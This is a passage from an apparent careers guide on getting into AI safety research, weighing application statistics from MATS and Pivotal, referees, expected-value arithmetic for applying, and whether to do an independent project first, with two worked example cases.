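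Take-home tests raise a similar concern. Greenhouse's *How anonymous take home tests mitigate bias and improve candidate odds* (2026) analysed about 384,000 applicants who submitted one. Women were slightly less likely to pass than men, even when graders could not see whose test they were grading. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, suggests that people with more free time may ignore the time limit, but it could not check this.

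At MATS, men and women who complete the application do about equally well. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met the mentors' standard in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures leave out everyone who gave up before finishing the form.

### References and context

BlueDot says most AI safety organisations care little about credentials, and that a project helps people without years of experience compete on more equal terms. Some employers do care little about degrees. But a reference from someone in the field works a little like a credential, and a person working alone in a town with no AI safety organisation can't easily get one.

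Of the 2,203 summer 2026 applicants to MATS, 250 had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and streams ranked them far more often than the rest. Streams ranked 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry unrelated to AI, compared with 9.2% of those without one. Neither gap shows that the referee caused it. Still, 140 of the 189 people whom streams ranked (74%) had no referee at a safety organisation.

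Contacts can also help people hear about openings. Pivotal Research offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it accepts, which gives insiders a reason to recommend people they already know. One adviser to career changers guesses that 30% to 50% of paid roles in the field never go through an open hiring round. Someone with experience in the field put the share at over 80% for senior roles but only about 20% for junior ones. If those guesses are roughly right, closed hiring is a smaller problem for newcomers than for the experienced professionals the adviser had in mind.

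The same adviser thinks many of these professionals have the skills but are rejected early because they don't know the field's main arguments, organisations and disagreements, or can't show that they do. A hiring manager at a small AI safety group replied that candidates don't need to know the vocabulary or the famous names, but must have thought seriously about the risks.

This explanation is hard to test because employers rarely tell people why they were rejected. The adviser expects context to count for less in experimental technical research than in policy or strategy, so the explanation probably matters less here. A project can also supply some of that context, since picking a current research question and knowing which earlier experiments to compare with requires learning part of the field.

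### What help is available

Most of the available help comes too late for the people who need it most, or pays for the wrong thing. BlueDot's grants pay for computing but not for the applicant's time, and only current and past participants in its project course can get them. The proposal takes under 15 minutes to complete. A grant could be very useful to someone with a free summer and no money for computing, but it does little for a nurse who works nights and has little time for a project.

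Fellowships pay people for their time, but only after they get in. People must also pass a screen before they can take a paid work test, such as METR's, or do Neel Nanda's paid trial.

Mentored part-time programmes such as SPAR are for people at an earlier stage. Participants can keep their jobs, but SPAR doesn't pay them. For someone with no contacts, SPAR may be better than an independent project because the mentor can later give them a reference.

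Programmes can also ask applicants to do less. Pivotal shortened its form for summer 2026 after concluding that time was a meaningful part of the burden of applying. The main part should now take most people under an hour, and each mentor's section 15 to 30 minutes.

### Apply now or do a project first?

BlueDot tells people with strong technical skills or a strong portfolio to apply first and do a project later. The hiring managers and researchers it spoke to said people often underestimate their experience or overestimate what a role requires.

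Pivotal published a calculator for the decision in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*. It amounts to this:

Value of applying = chance of acceptance × (fellowship pay + other benefits − income given up) + value of what the applicant learns − cost of applying

In Pivotal's example, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of getting into the fellowship. It pays £7,500, she values its other benefits at £8,000, and she would give up £3,000 from part-time work. The application takes four hours, which cost her £80, and teaches her something worth £10. Applying is worth 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80 = £180 to her, and would still be worthwhile if her chance were only 0.6%.

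By the same arithmetic, a project is much harder to justify. A 40-hour project done only for this application, at £20 an hour, would have to raise her chance by 6.4 percentage points, from 2% to 8.4%, to pay for itself. Nobody knows whether a typical project does that. If she used it in four similar applications, a rise of about 1.6 points in each would be enough, and she might also learn a lot. A project therefore makes more sense for someone who will use it in applications over a year than for someone preparing for one deadline.

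The £8,000 is a guess, and Pivotal has an interest in attracting applicants, but the undergraduate still comes out £20 ahead if the other benefits are worth nothing. Pivotal's second example is a professional with a 10% chance who would give up £16,000 in salary. This person comes out £20 behind if the form takes three hours and £40 ahead if it takes two.

An applicant objected in the comments that some people already make as many applications as they have energy for, so each new one replaces another application rather than free time. The applicant added that most people applying to a very selective programme may have almost no chance, while a few have a good one, and that repeated rejection without feedback is demoralising and teaches people very little. Pivotal replied that someone who hates applying can put a higher price on their time, perhaps £200 an hour. At that price the undergraduate's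 application loses £540, so Pivotal's reply implies that some people shouldn't apply.

Others go further and say people should stop applying and start working. One newcomer prioritized applications for about seven months, then began offering specific help to people already working on the problems that seemed most urgent. The newcomer recommends this only to people who can motivate themselves and have enough money to fall back on, and had support from a charity that provides free or cheap food and lodging. The advice is good for a small group, but someone who has to pay rent might work for free for months and still need to apply for a job.

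Applying early to MATS has few hidden downsides. MATS says that an earlier application doesn't count against anyone and that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. There is more reason to hold off at Anthropic, where applicants usually have to wait 12 months before applying again.

Applicants can also save time by applying to fewer streams within MATS. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that people who applied to more streams did better mainly because they were stronger applicants, and that the extra applications made little difference after controlling for composite scores.

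Rejection letters are a poor guide to what to do next. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 review of letters from more than 20 organisations, found that almost all encourage people to reapply and that publishing work is among the most common suggestions. Many programmes send all rejected applicants the same letter, so the suggestion may be unrelated to why a particular person was rejected.

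### Do people do better the second time?

About a quarter of summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares how often streams ranked them:

| Group | Returning | First-time | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 15.2% | 6.2% | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| Empirical applicants who reached mentors | 25.9% | 14.6% | 1.8 | 11.3 |

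The ratio between the two groups is smaller among people who reached mentors, but the gap in percentage points is larger, because both groups had a much better chance by that stage.

Returning applicants seem to have gained at least as much from mentors' choices as from getting through the earlier steps, although the analysis concludes that the earlier steps mattered most. By its own counts, about 49% of returning applicants reached mentors on the empirical track, compared with 31% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. Mentors then favoured the returning group by a ratio of 1.8, even though the two groups had nearly equal composite scores by that point (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors apparently saw something in returning applicants that the composite did not measure.

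The form recorded only whether these people had applied before, not when, how close they had come, or what they did in between. So we can't conclude that they had been rejected, done a project and come back stronger. Some will have finished a degree, changed jobs or completed another fellowship, and they all knew what the form was like.

The difference in the first row could come entirely from who chooses to reapply. Suppose MATS rejects 1,000 people. Of these, 100 came close and would have a 30% chance of being ranked next time, and the other 900 would have a 4% chance. If everyone reapplied, streams would rank 66 of them, or 6.6%. If instead 80 of the near misses and only 100 of the others reapplied, streams would rank 24 of the first group and four of the second. That is 28 of 180, or 15.6%, more than double the earlier rate even though no one has improved.

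MATS could learn more by recording each person's earlier result, as the analysis recommends. It could then compare near misses who did a project with near misses who didn't, although more determined people would probably still be more likely to do projects. Offering project grants to a random half of the near misses would be a fairer test.

### Does tougher selection find better researchers?

People who apply repeatedly may become better researchers, or they may only get better at applying. One critic, who hires for another organisation in the field, argued in an online exchange that the typical MATS fellow had become worse as competition increased. The critic said that half of recent fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival.

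Someone from MATS disagreed and said that fellows' technical ability had risen on every measure, including mentors' ratings, coding scores and later jobs. They also pointed out that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic answered that a falling acceptance rate gives people a reason to optimise for the selection process, so it can't be evidence that the process works.

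The critic is right about the acceptance rate, but the MATS analysis doesn't settle the rest. Mentors' average ratings barely changed between cohorts 6 and 9, which fits neither a steady rise nor a steep decline. Higher coding scores are also weak support, because they predicted those ratings poorly.

Part of the disagreement is about what the fellowship is for. The person from MATS said that mentors increasingly want people who can carry out experiments, and approved of this. The critic wanted people who understand which problems matter most. A third participant, who mentors at MATS, noted that fellows' careers benefit most from work they can show, even when a mentor would like them to spend three months thinking. Independent projects are also biased towards questions that produce something visible in a few weeks. This seems hard to avoid when the applicant is a stranger, because a reviewer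 can't assess thinking that nobody wrote down.

### Two cases

The hours and limits in these cases are suggestions, and no study has tested them.

An engineer with eight years of experience building reliable server software, but only five free hours a week around a full-time job and two children, should apply for jobs before starting a project. She might spend four hours reading about the employers' work, three rewriting her CV and two on each of four applications, a total of 15 hours, or three weeks. If she gets interviews, she should prepare for them. If she gets none, she could spend 20 hours repairing a safety tool that one of these employers uses, then send four more applications.

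That comes to 43 hours, and she should stop there and ask someone who hires for such posts what is missing. Eight rejections would not prove that she is unsuitable, because even with a 10% chance of an interview from each application, she would have a 43% chance of getting none. But a second project would take another month of evenings, and she would only be guessing at what she needed to show.

Suppose a computer science student has good grades, no research experience and 80 free hours over the summer. If MATS is open, he can spend two hours on its first form, since a rejection won't count against him and he can reuse much of what he learns about himself from writing it. He can spend another nine hours applying to SPAR. Then he should do a project, because unlike the engineer, he has almost nothing else to show.

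He could allow 40 hours for it, with five for choosing a question, 25 for experiments and ten for checking and writing. If the basic experiment still doesn't run after ten hours of experiments, he should switch to a smaller one. At 40 hours he should publish what he has, even if the result is negative, and use the remaining 29 hours for applications that mention it. He shouldn't start a second project until someone who does this kind of research has criticised the first. If SPAR accepts him, he should do SPAR instead, because he has no referee who has seen him do research.
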